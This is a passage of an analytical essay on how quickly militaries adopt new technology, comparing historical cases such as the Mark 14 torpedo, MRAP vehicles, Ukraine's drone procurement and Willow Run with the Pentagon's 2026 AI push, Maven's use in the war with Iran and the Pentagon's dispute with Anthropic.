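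The Pentagon's newest drone office will test this. Its founding memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, puts its director directly under the deputy secretary, with authority to develop, buy, field and sustain nearly all unmanned systems. MeriTalk reports that the office also oversees the services' money for related programmes. Oversight of that money was one of Replicator's weak points.

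In November 2026 the office announced its first results. The statement, reproduced in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), lists more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, more than 100 unmanned boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, for about $782 million that year. About 94 percent of this equipment is for defence against drones, and all of it went to a single regional command, Central Command, which had just fought a war. The attack drones amount to roughly one month of the output planned for the five LUCAS factories. The office has only existed since the end of June, so it must have inherited some of these deliveries from the groups it absorbed.

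The statement reports deliveries, not how well units use the systems. The office must next supply the Pacific, Europe and the rest of the forces, a task at which earlier offices struggled. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command looks like an attempt to avoid this problem by creating a force solely to use these weapons, much as the 509th existed to drop one kind of bomb. This might work for long-range attack drones, but it would do less for an infantry battalion that needs its own drones. It also risks the isolation that critics saw in the early history of tanks and aircraft.

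### Which side would AGI fall on?

An AGI planning tool resembles the special projects that succeeded. A few hundred planners in the main headquarters could run it, and a project office could deliver it to them directly. It would produce orders, which every unit already knows how to receive. A CSET study of the 18th Airborne Corps found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The hand-over problem would return if the plans called for tactics the troops had never practised, or depended on data that thousands of units had to report in a new format.

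The drone force could resemble either kind of project. If soldiers throughout the army have to fly, carry and repair the drones, it resembles Replicator. If the drones need only a few operators, the office that built them could run them with its own people, with almost no hand-over. Nobody yet has the technology for this second version. Kumar put one threshold at about 30 machines, beyond which coordinating them becomes much harder. She also said that Replicator never tested the supply chains as an order for hundreds of thousands of drones would. The Manhattan Project shows that a separate office can build enormous factories, but it took almost three years with first claim on the country's materials, and it needed to produce only a few bombs.

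An AGI developer would already have much of what such an office needs. It has its own money, chooses its staff, and buys scarce chips in bulk, and its leaders can usually get a meeting with the president. But it would lack the legal authority to accept a security risk on the government's behalf or order a brigade to use its software. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, but Groves held the priority rating and made the decisions. The most likely arrangement for AGI is similar, with a small government office that holds the legal authority and a company that does most of the work.

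Such an office would depend on a company whose staff might refuse to do the work. The Pentagon could replace Google when it withdrew from Maven, but it might not be able to replace the only company with AGI. Steckler describes a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and resignations at OpenAI and Google DeepMind after those companies signed military contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded. Groves's scientists had doubts too, but most believed they were racing Hitler, and few left.

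Special projects also depend on senior officials, who are few. When someone at Brookings asked how quickly the Pentagon could run fifty Replicators at once, Allen said the limits were the deputy secretary's time and the shortage of programme managers as good as his. AGI might do much of the managers' work, but it could not so easily replace the deputy secretary, because generals defer to her position. A government could push one or two AGI projects past its bureaucracy this way. If it tried to do the same for everything the forces do, most of the projects would lose the senior officials' attention that made the method work.

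## What war did and did not speed up in existing forces

A government can put only a few projects under a special office, so most of its forces would have to change from within. War has sped up this kind of change in some forces but not in others. People who expect quick change often point to war, arguing that when soldiers are dying, leaders stop defending old habits and officials stop insisting on paperwork. Some forces have behaved this way, but others have taken two years or more, in the middle of a war, to act on problems that their own troops had reported.

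### A torpedo that failed for 21 months

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American submarines carried a torpedo called the Mark 14, which had three serious faults. It ran about 11 feet deeper than the crew set it, so it often passed under the target. Its magnetic exploder, a secret device meant to detonate the warhead beneath a ship's keel, often went off too early or not at all. Its contact exploder tended to fail on a square hit because the impact crushed part of it.

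Evidence of the torpedo's problems appeared in the first weeks of the war, when submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011). In late January 1942 the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for the torpedo, sent experts to Pearl Harbor. A staff officer there recalled that the leading expert turned a torpedo's gyroscope backwards during a drill. The officer caught and corrected the mistake, but the expert's report still blamed the crews.

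Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, believed his captains' reports that their torpedoes ran too deep. On 20 June 1942 he had torpedoes fired into fishing nets to measure their depth. By then American submarines had fired more than 800 in combat, about a year's production. The Bureau of Ordnance rejected his result, so he repeated the test, and on 1 August it conceded the fault.

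The magnetic exploder stayed in use for almost another year. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), an official Navy history, nearly all the captains who suspected it was faulty asked permission to switch it off, and their superiors refused. Some switched it off anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used extra torpedoes. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, finally ordered the exploders off on 24 June 1943. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had led the device's development and now had Lockwood's old job in Australia, gave in only when the head of the Navy ordered him to.

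The remaining defect was in the contact exploder. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired one dud after another into a tanker that could no longer move. At the end of August Lockwood's men fired torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii, recovered one that had not exploded and found the weak part, and by October they had a remedy. Zimmerman (2013) quotes the historian Clay Blair, who wrote that the fleet fixed each defect "always over the stubborn opposition of the Bureau of Ordnance".

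Engineering took little of the 21 months. The Bureau conceded the depth fault six weeks after the first net test, and the fleet corrected the contact exploder within about two months of the cliff test. Most of the time went to persuading people to run the tests or accept the results. The Bureau had some excuse, because the faults hid one another. Correcting the depth did not produce many more sinkings, which made it harder to tell who was right. Torpedoes also cost about $10,000 each, so the Navy had hardly tested them. Matthews records two live shots before full production, one of which failed.

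According to a television documentary that Matthews also quotes, the Bureau consulted Albert Einstein for $25 a day. Einstein worked out that the firing pin was bending on impact and suggested a cushioning space at the front of the warhead, but the Navy never pursued the idea. If the story is accurate, the Navy had a correct diagnosis from one of the cleverest people alive and still left its crews to find the fault themselves. The Navy might have ignored an AGI too. But an AGI could also have read every patrol report and taken the pattern straight to Nimitz, who acted promptly once Lockwood showed him the evidence.

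War did speed things up in one sense. The Navy had run no controlled test of the torpedo in the fifteen years of peace after 1926, but it corrected the weapon after 21 months of fighting. That was still slow for a total war against a dangerous enemy, since the torpedo's users knew within weeks that something was wrong.

### German submarines off the American coast

The US Navy had a different problem in the Atlantic, where German submarines (U-boats) began sinking merchant ships off the American east coast in January 1942. The British had warned of "a heavy concentration off the North American seaboard", according to Legion Magazine. The best defence was also well known. Canada had been organising merchant ships into convoys escorted by warships since 1939, and it used naval intelligence to route shipping away from the U-boats.

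The Americans were short of ships. On 22 December 1941 the admiral responsible for the coast reported that a surfaced U-boat could outrun every vessel he had. On average he could use about two destroyers a day. The Army's airmen had to help with the patrols, though *The AAF in the Battle of the Atlantic* notes that before the war they had been neither assigned nor trained to hunt submarines. By August 1942 the U-boats had sunk roughly 600 ships in the western Atlantic.

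The Navy began coastal convoys in mid-May, after about four months, once it had received new patrol craft and taken escorts from the ocean convoys. By July an officer keeping the command's war diary was recording success. HistoryNet puts the escort force at about 14 destroyers and 35 smaller vessels. A force that small suggests the Navy could have started earlier, although every destroyer it moved would have left other ships less protected.

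The Americans took longer to fix their organisation than their shortage of ships. In *Military Misfortunes*, the political scientist Eliot Cohen and the historian John Gooch divide military failures into failures to learn, to anticipate and to adapt (quoted in Sloan 2019). The 1942 campaign against the U-boats is one of the book's five cases (discussed in Doughty, *A Review Essay on Military Misfortunes*), and they class it as a failure to learn. The Americans had watched Britain fight the U-boats for two years and had taken an interest in British equipment, but they did not copy the central organisation that gathered intelligence and directed ships and aircraft together.

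The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic* describes the American effort as poorly coordinated from January 1942 through April 1943. On 20 May 1943, Admiral Ernest King created the Tenth Fleet, a headquarters with no ships of its own, to take control of the whole effort. Creating it required no shipbuilding or new technology, but it came a year after the first coastal convoys.

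### Vehicles and a manual for Iraq

The wars in Iraq did not threaten the survival of the United States, so they are a weaker test of the claim, but they are probably closer to most of the wars a state with AGI would fight.

On 17 February 2005 Marine commanders asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect the blast of a bomb buried in the road. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) found that the Pentagon had known about the threat and the vehicles before it invaded Iraq in 2003. A marine in an armoured Humvee, the standard light truck, was four to five times as likely to be killed or hurt as a marine in a mine-resistant vehicle.

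The Marine Corps responded with a better-armoured Humvee instead. In June 2005 its commandant decided to replace all its Humvees in Iraq with this model, which was the quickest protection available because it was already in production. The command that handled urgent requests treated this as the answer and in August stopped work on the mine-resistant vehicles, though the new Humvee gave poor protection against bombs exploding underneath it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had just issued a faster procedure for urgent needs shared by several services, and the Inspector General concluded that the command could and should have asked to use it. Emergency purchasing rules help little if the office handling a request thinks it has already dealt with the problem.

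Commanders asked again in May and July 2006. On 2 May 2007 Robert Gates, who had become defence secretary the previous December, made the vehicles the Pentagon's top acquisition priority. By November 2008 the Pentagon had shipped 12,073 of them to the war zone. The decision came more than two years after the first request, and mass delivery took another eighteen months.

GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) explains how the Pentagon bought these vehicles quickly. Officials kept the requirements to a minimum and asked for designs that already existed. They signed contracts with nine firms, because no single firm could build enough, and bought at least four vehicles from each for testing. One firm could not deliver in time and another's vehicles were not good enough. Five firms got nearly all the orders. The Pentagon ordered thousands of vehicles before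 operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. To save time, workers added the radios and other electronics afterwards at a government site in South Carolina. They had to work out 27 main layouts and, in one firm's vehicles, turn a rack sideways.

Congress provided more than $22 billion, and the Army was left with vehicles from five manufacturers that would be expensive to maintain. The speed depended on money, existing designs and a willingness to repair mistakes later. Steckler says that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the years of delay. The Center for Public Integrity counts 2,145 troops killed by roadside bombs up to November 2008, but that figure covers the whole war and does not show how many the vehicles would have saved.

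The Army and Marine Corps were also slow to change how they fought. In July 2003 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, publicly described the resistance in Iraq as a guerrilla campaign. The Army's last full manual on fighting insurgents was nearly twenty years old. The Army had turned away from the subject after Vietnam, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, disliked calling the conflict a guerrilla war. The Army issued a stopgap manual in October 2004. Work on a full replacement began after David Petraeus, a general who specialised in the subject, took over the Army's main centre for doctrine in October 2005. The two services published it in December 2006.

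Writing and revising the manual took about a year, and more than two years had passed before that work began. AGI could have shortened the year to days and might have produced a better manual. It could not have appointed Petraeus, and it would have had trouble persuading a defence secretary who avoided the word "insurgency" to accept a manual on the subject.

Even after the new doctrine was published, American forces in Iraq did not apply it widely until 2007, when Petraeus took command and the president sent more troops. Violence fell later that year, though historians still disagree about how much the doctrine contributed.

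### How Ukraine cut years to weeks

Ukraine is the best evidence that war can clear away bureaucracy. Steckler reports that Ukraine cut the time needed to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, by a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, also gives times for the other stages, based partly on interviews.

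| Stage | Before the 2022 invasion | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Up to 3 months, often 2 weeks for drones |
| Contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

If the stages run one after another, a new system used to take at least seven years or so, and now takes six months to two and a half years. Production is now the longest stage, so cutting approval time further, from two weeks to two days, would barely shorten the total.

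Part of the improvement comes from a change in what Ukraine buys. The old figures are mostly for weapons from a state-owned conglomerate with Soviet roots, and the new ones are mostly for commercial products from private firms. The old system was also exceptionally bad, so a country with a better one would have less to gain. Between 2014 and 2020, the old system met only 13 percent of the general staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment, and some research projects had run for twenty years with few results.

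The two-week approval skips most of the formal procedure and allows new systems only limited use. This permission is valid only in wartime, and officials expect to put every system through the full process when the fighting ends.

The war with Russia began in 2014, but CSIS found that Ukraine's acquisition system kept its Soviet character for the next eight years. Senior leaders at first doubted the value of cheap drones, and later had the same doubts about models controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot cut off from the pilot. An analyst told Steckler that Russia gained an early advantage before the demands of front-line units prevailed. The reforms came piecemeal. *Defence Procurement in Ukraine* records that a new procurement system started work in December 2023. The government first allowed money for drones to go straight from the state budget to military units in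 December 2024.

Quick approvals were tolerable because the equipment was cheap. *Embracing Drone Diversity* (Kunertova, 2025) puts the cost of a first-person-view drone at under $500, so a bad batch wastes little money. Feedback is also quick. The Modern War Institute describes manufacturers who put a QR code on each drone, which soldiers scan to reach the support team when something goes wrong. In 1942, a submarine captain with a complaint had to wait until he returned to port and then argue with an office in Washington.

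In the same war, Ukraine took far longer to adopt the F-16, an expensive fighter that needs highly trained people. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have the jets, and Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024. Steckler adds that Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and that there were crashes linked to pilot error. Foreign governments controlled part of that timetable, but they did not cause the crashes.

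In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that other countries can borrow particular practices from Ukraine, such as placing engineers with combat units, but cannot reproduce the system without a comparable war. In Ruzic's account, the system depends on a threat to the nation's existence, which makes people accept personal risks and loose rules that they would otherwise reject. If so, a government that merely feared losing a race to AGI would get only some of the benefit.

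### Willow Run and the one-year factory

Factories are the hardest part to speed up. The best-known example of speeding one up is Willow Run in Michigan, where Ford mass-produced the B-24 bomber during the Second World War. The AI 2027 scenario uses Willow Run to estimate how fast superintelligence could convert industry.

Scott Alexander, one of those authors, explains the reasoning in the Astral Codex Ten post that also imagines a race with China. The government asked Ford for a bomber factory, and three years later it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and existing factories and staff. Alexander and his co-authors expect superintelligent AI to have all of these advantages. Investors would rush to provide the money, and governments would help for fear of falling behind. An AI company could buy the factories, since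 by 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. The AI would also be more talented than any human manager. They conclude that superintelligence could do in one year what took officials in the 1940s three.

Alexander admits that he is "skeptical" of this, though he credits his colleagues with careful work and says his only basis for objecting is "vague heuristics".

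The plant's history gives him firmer grounds. Ford's production chief proposed making a bomber an hour in January 1941, and builders started work that spring. The first bomber made entirely by Ford came off the line in September 1942, and the plant had finished only 56 aircraft by the end of that year. Ford had made expensive steel dies for stamping out identical parts, as it did for cars, but the Army kept changing the design. Workers faced long journeys or poor housing and left almost as fast as Ford could hire them. The early bombers went mostly to training units. The plant reached a bomber an hour in the spring of 1944. Alexander's three years are therefore about right, but the plant produced very little in the first two.

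Superintelligence could have prevented some of this. It might have foreseen the trouble with the dies, or planned the design changes to cause less disruption. Robots would not have needed housing, but somebody would have had to build them first. Pouring concrete, cutting steel and installing thousands of machines would still have taken time. The argument does not show that these savings add up to two-thirds of the total. The one-year figure is a guess that superintelligence would be about three times as fast as Ford, and it could be too low or too high.

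Ford also had advantages that a new drone force might lack. The B-24 had flown before Ford was asked to build it, and a supply chain for its parts existed. The war economy was already growing when the project began, ten months before Pearl Harbor. Ford also only had to deliver the bombers, while other people trained the crews, built the airfields and worked out how to use the planes.

One year looks more reasonable for simple products. Ukrainian firms usually fill a drone contract within three months to a year without superintelligence. AGI would have a smaller advantage than the superintelligence in the scenario.

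### Which barriers would a total war remove?

Steckler considers what would happen to his eight barriers if the United States fought a total war with an equal, such as China. He expects the political obstacles to ease first. Congress would stop arguing over individual budget lines, and public resistance to military AI would mostly vanish, although party conflict could return if the war dragged on. Bureaucracy would speed up at the same time, as it did after Pearl Harbor, when the government set up the War Production Board within weeks.

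He thinks military culture would resist at first and then yield once the consequences became real, as it did in Ukraine. It may eventually yield, but the case of the Mark 14 torpedo suggests that this could take a long time. Submarine crews felt the consequences from the first weeks of the war, but officials at the Bureau of Ordnance felt them much later because they were not the ones firing the torpedoes.

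A major war would speed up testing, but no commander would accept equipment that put his own troops in too much danger. Steckler therefore expects such a war to favour large numbers of cheap, less capable weapons over the most advanced autonomous ones, as the war in Ukraine has done. War might give a state a huge drone force sooner but delay one that needs few people.

Technical problems would get more money and better engineers, though the hardest might remain unsolved. AGI would help most with these problems, but Steckler's grading does not account for it. Some oversight would loosen, but he cannot imagine leaders soon giving up their authority to approve the use of force.

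Integration and industry would remain obstacles the longest. Integration stays complex even when the need is urgent. American factories could expand, but they depend on China for batteries, rare earths and many of the simpler chips, and Ukraine has tried for years to do without Chinese parts and has not yet succeeded. American labour is also expensive. A Ukrainian drone maker told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000.

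The United States supported its allies for two years before entering the Second World War, which gave its industry time to prepare. Steckler doubts that the next war would allow this, and concludes that what the forces have built and practised before it starts will matter far more than what they improvise. By this reasoning, a state that acquired AGI at the outbreak of a war would be in a poor position, at least for anything that had to be manufactured.

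### What separates the quick cases from the slow ones

It helps to divide each delay at the point where someone with enough authority accepted that there was a problem.

| Case | Need evident | Accepted by someone able to act | Remedy | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo | December 1941 | August 1942 to August 1943, one fault at a time | October 1943 | The designers' denial, faults that hid one another |
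| Defence against U-boats | January 1942 | Spring 1942 for convoys, spring 1943 for a single headquarters | May 1942 and May 1943 | Too few ships, divided command |
| Mine-resistant vehicles | February 2005 | May 2007 | 12,073 shipped by November 2008 | A rival solution already in production |
| Counterinsurgency manual | July 2003 | October 2005 | December 2006 | Reluctance to recognise the kind of war |
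| Ukraine's drone approvals | February 2022 | No single date | Two weeks by early 2025 | Old rules, doubts among leaders |
| Willow Run | January 1941 | Early 1941 | A bomber an hour by spring 1944 | Construction, labour, design changes |

The wait for acceptance took about 27 of the 41 months for the manual and 27 of the 45 for the vehicles. At Willow Run, almost all of the delay came after acceptance. War fairly reliably shortens the delay after acceptance, because money and permission become easy to get. The wait for acceptance ends when the right person is convinced, and war guarantees that there will be evidence but not that it will convince them.

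That evidence works faster when failure is visible to the people in charge. Ukrainian leaders could see that they were losing ground, but officials in Washington couldn't tell whether a torpedo had missed because it was defective or because the captain had aimed badly. Most of the remedies also needed a particular leader, such as Lockwood, King, Gates or Petraeus, to overrule an office that was content with its own answer. Ukraine relied less on one person, because its units could buy cheap drones themselves and drop the ones that failed. Where equipment was expensive or took years to make, as at Willow Run, an early start mattered more.

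These conditions favour drones over an AI planning tool. When a drone misses its target, its unit can see the miss on camera and try another drone the next day. A bad plan is harder to recognise, since commanders can blame its failure on the troops, the weather or the enemy, much as the Bureau blamed its crews. A planning tool would probably come into use quickly in a war because it needs few permissions, but it might take much longer to discover that its advice was poor.

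These cases don't establish how much war generally speeds up adoption. Historians write about the Mark 14 because it was a scandal and about Willow Run because it was a triumph, but they rarely write about the many requests that an army handled at an ordinary pace. Averaging six famous cases would therefore be meaningless. The start dates are also open to argument. For example, Ukraine's reform looks quick from a later start date, but it took about ten years if counted from 2014.

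## What happened when the Pentagon ordered its AI barriers removed

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to use orders to bypass its own procedures. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the main order on 9 January, seven weeks before the United States went to war with Iran. The year is therefore a fair test of what a defence secretary's orders can speed up, and of what difference a war makes. None of the AI systems involved was AGI, but an AGI would need the same approvals, contracts, computers and willing users.

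### The orders of January and June

In a strategy memorandum issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered the whole Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive non-statutory rules and send other obstacles upwards for an immediate decision. The obstacles he listed included authority to operate, testing, contracting, hiring and data sharing. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes a speech in which he said, "We are blowing up these barriers."

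Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release. He told the chief digital and AI officer to arrange this with suppliers, and made it a primary criterion for buying models.

He then named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader who would show progress to the deputy secretary every month. One was GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. Agent Network, which develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, comes closest to an AGI planning tool. Swarm Forge, in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI, is more relevant to a drone force. All seven had to give a first demonstration with real users within six months, by 9 July.

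Parts of the memorandum tried to change incentives as well as rules. An office that refused the AI chief's request for data had seven days to justify the refusal, and exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose resources. These measures partly address Carroll's complaint that officials are blamed for security breaches but not for delay. Hegseth also acknowledged the tradeoff, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

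President Trump extended the effort to the intelligence agencies on 5 June, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The White House text has four headings: adopting AI, adapting commercial products, assuring that systems are reliable and controllable, and keeping commanders accountable. It gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires new models to be in use within a month, but the wording in the public text is only "without delay". The 30-day target comes from Hegseth's strategy.

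Trump did not provide money. His memorandum calls for secure computing centres and a test range for AI, subject to whatever Congress appropriates.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The year's most notable results came from Maven, a targeting system that began as a small Pentagon office in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as was possible before it existed.

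AI's contribution to this is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry say that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets that day. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, says that the system suggested "hundreds". A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that the military mainly used it to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still chose the targets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told Tech Policy Press that the thousand strikes might not have been due to AI at all, since planners may have had many of the targets on file before the war.

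The evidence for the rise from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 is even weaker. CSIS traces it to one anonymous official quoted in Manson's book. As GZERO Media (2026) reports her account, the figures count targets that the system could process, not targets that anyone attacked or checked. Forces struck 13,000 targets in the 38-day campaign, or about 340 a day, which is about a third of what Maven could supposedly handle before it had a language model.

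Something other than target-finding probably set the pace after the first day, and munitions are a good candidate. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the war revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory. An AGI that found 50,000 targets a day would run into the same limit.

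None of the official figures measures accuracy. In the latest public test, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven has probably improved since, but Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to measure the gap. A Pentagon spokesperson says in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent from one month to the next during the war. Usage at one point reached about 20 billion tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. When asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war.

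On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the death toll at over 170, mostly students, while Kane and Chaudhry put it at 156. The evidence so far, they say, points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct AI error. The faster process may still have contributed, because analysts who have less time for each target are less likely to notice that a file is out of date. Defense One (2026) warned in March that the push for quick deployment threatened to overwhelm planners' ability to validate their data. Steckler's judgment that the strikes brought no strategic success does not depend on whether the targets were correct.

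Little of this was due to Hegseth's order. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they were bringing Claude to classified networks, fourteen months before the strategy appeared, and Maven had been spreading through the forces for years. Palantir claims that the number of users doubles every six months, from which CSIS calculates about 80,000 in 2026. The war shows that forces can greatly increase their use of a system they already have, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly an order can bring in a new one.

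### More suppliers and many more users

The Pentagon brought in new suppliers quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May it expanded the list of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, names the companies in that month's agreements as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, the original supplier, is not among them. Some of the eight are better known for chips or data centres than for leading models, so the Pentagon did not gain eight replacements for Claude.

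Ordinary use of AI grew faster than the use of carriers, radios or drones ever had. Michael said that 80,000 Pentagon personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and that 1.5 million, about 43 percent of the workforce, were using them in June 2026. The starting figure was very low because GenAI.mil had only opened that December, but more than a million people still took up a new tool in six months.

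They could do so because hardly anyone had to agree. A clerk can open a website and draft a memo without new equipment, a new manual or a general's permission. Michael's own example was drafting a report to Congress, which he said AI had cut from 200 hours of staff time to five. Rogelberg notes that the quality of such work is unproven. The figures also don't show how often each person used the tools, and someone who tried a chatbot once might count as a user.

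In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that with Claude on a home computer they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official also said that GenAI.mil could not work inside their inbox or connect to other programs. Connecting a model to the systems where people keep their work requires far more permissions than putting it on a website.

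Even adding models to the GenAI.mil website took longer than promised. In January Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly promised that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would join the site that month. It arrived seven months late, on 31 August, together with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and both had clearance only for sensitive unclassified data. The delay happened even though a board with the power to waive rules backed Hegseth's promise. This is not a strict test of the 30-day target, since taking on a new supplier is harder than updating an existing supplier's model, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published how long its updates take.

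### The deadlines that passed

Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for demonstrating the seven projects and had said nothing about their status. That is slightly too harsh, because GenAI.mil already had a great many users and two of the military projects had shown some progress. In early June, Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that the Pentagon had picked 25 companies for a Swarm Forge event. Later that month, Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reported the launch of Agent Network. But a launch nearly six months into a six-month project suggests that getting started took most of the time, and neither the selection nor the launch was a demonstration by the troops who would use the result. It is unclear whether those demonstrations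 have happened since August, and outsiders would not know if they took place in secret.

Security approval has sped up less than the choice of supplier. The survey commissioned by Second Front, which Defense One reported in May, found no approval that took less than six months. Stanley said in September that new ways of buying had cut the time to select a supplier "from months to single-digit days", but he called authority to operate one of the bottlenecks that are "really really hard to get around". Going from a call for proposals to permission to run the software could still take 18 months, and his office was testing AI tools to shorten the process. The January order had directed officials to make full use of their existing powers over security approval. CSET found that more than a decade of earlier attention had also failed to solve the problem.

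In the defence act for 2026, Congress had meanwhile ordered the Pentagon to set up three AI bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The first, a task force to create sandboxes (isolated computing environments where people can safely experiment with AI), was due by April, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025). The second, a team to assess AI models and set standards for them, was due by June, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The third, the AI Futures Steering Committee, was due by 1 April, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

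Kane and Chaudhry say none of the three groups existed in mid-August, although they call the third a governance subcommittee and seem to mean the steering committee. The Pentagon may have set some of them up since. The next public check is the report that the steering committee owes Congress on 31 January 2027. The committee's absence would matter particularly for AGI, because its job includes studying the technologies that might lead there (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Pentagon set up a board to remove rules more readily than it set up the groups that were supposed to judge what it was buying.

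### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also created a delay. Hegseth wanted the latest models immediately, but he also wanted every new AI contract to permit "any lawful use". These demands conflicted in January 2026 because Anthropic supplied the only leading model on the classified networks, and its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

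Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until the 27th to accept the new terms. It refused on the 26th. The war with Iran began on the 28th, with Claude running inside Maven. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude's presence in Pentagon systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, while the military was still using Claude in the war, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

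The Barrier Removal Board can waive the Pentagon's own rules, but it could not waive Anthropic's limits, which were a private company's terms of sale. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) linked the ultimatum to the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put a defence order at the front of a factory's queue. An order for a company's engineers to keep improving a model for purposes they object to would have been much harder to enforce. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead.

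Replacing Claude took months. CSIS quotes Michael explaining that he could not simply turn on another model because classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on". On 10 September, just over a week after the 180 days ran out, he told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had switched "months ago". Plans to put Claude on GenAI.mil had also collapsed.

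This episode supports both sides of the argument about bypassing bureaucracy. Pressure from the top clearly worked, because new models were running inside a classified targeting system less than six months after the removal order, while an approval usually takes 12 to 18 months. It may have helped that the Pentagon was putting the models into a platform it had already approved, which Palantir says can work with many suppliers' models. But much of the effort went into replacing something the forces already had.

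Michael disputes that the time was wasted. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, and that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. CSIS supports his account of a single supplier, at least for Maven, but it is hard to reconcile with IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, which says that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Grok with a direct part in the campaign.

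The case is still in the courts. In late August, a federal district judge found the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The judges ruled two to one that the Pentagon had ample support for regarding Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the full court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

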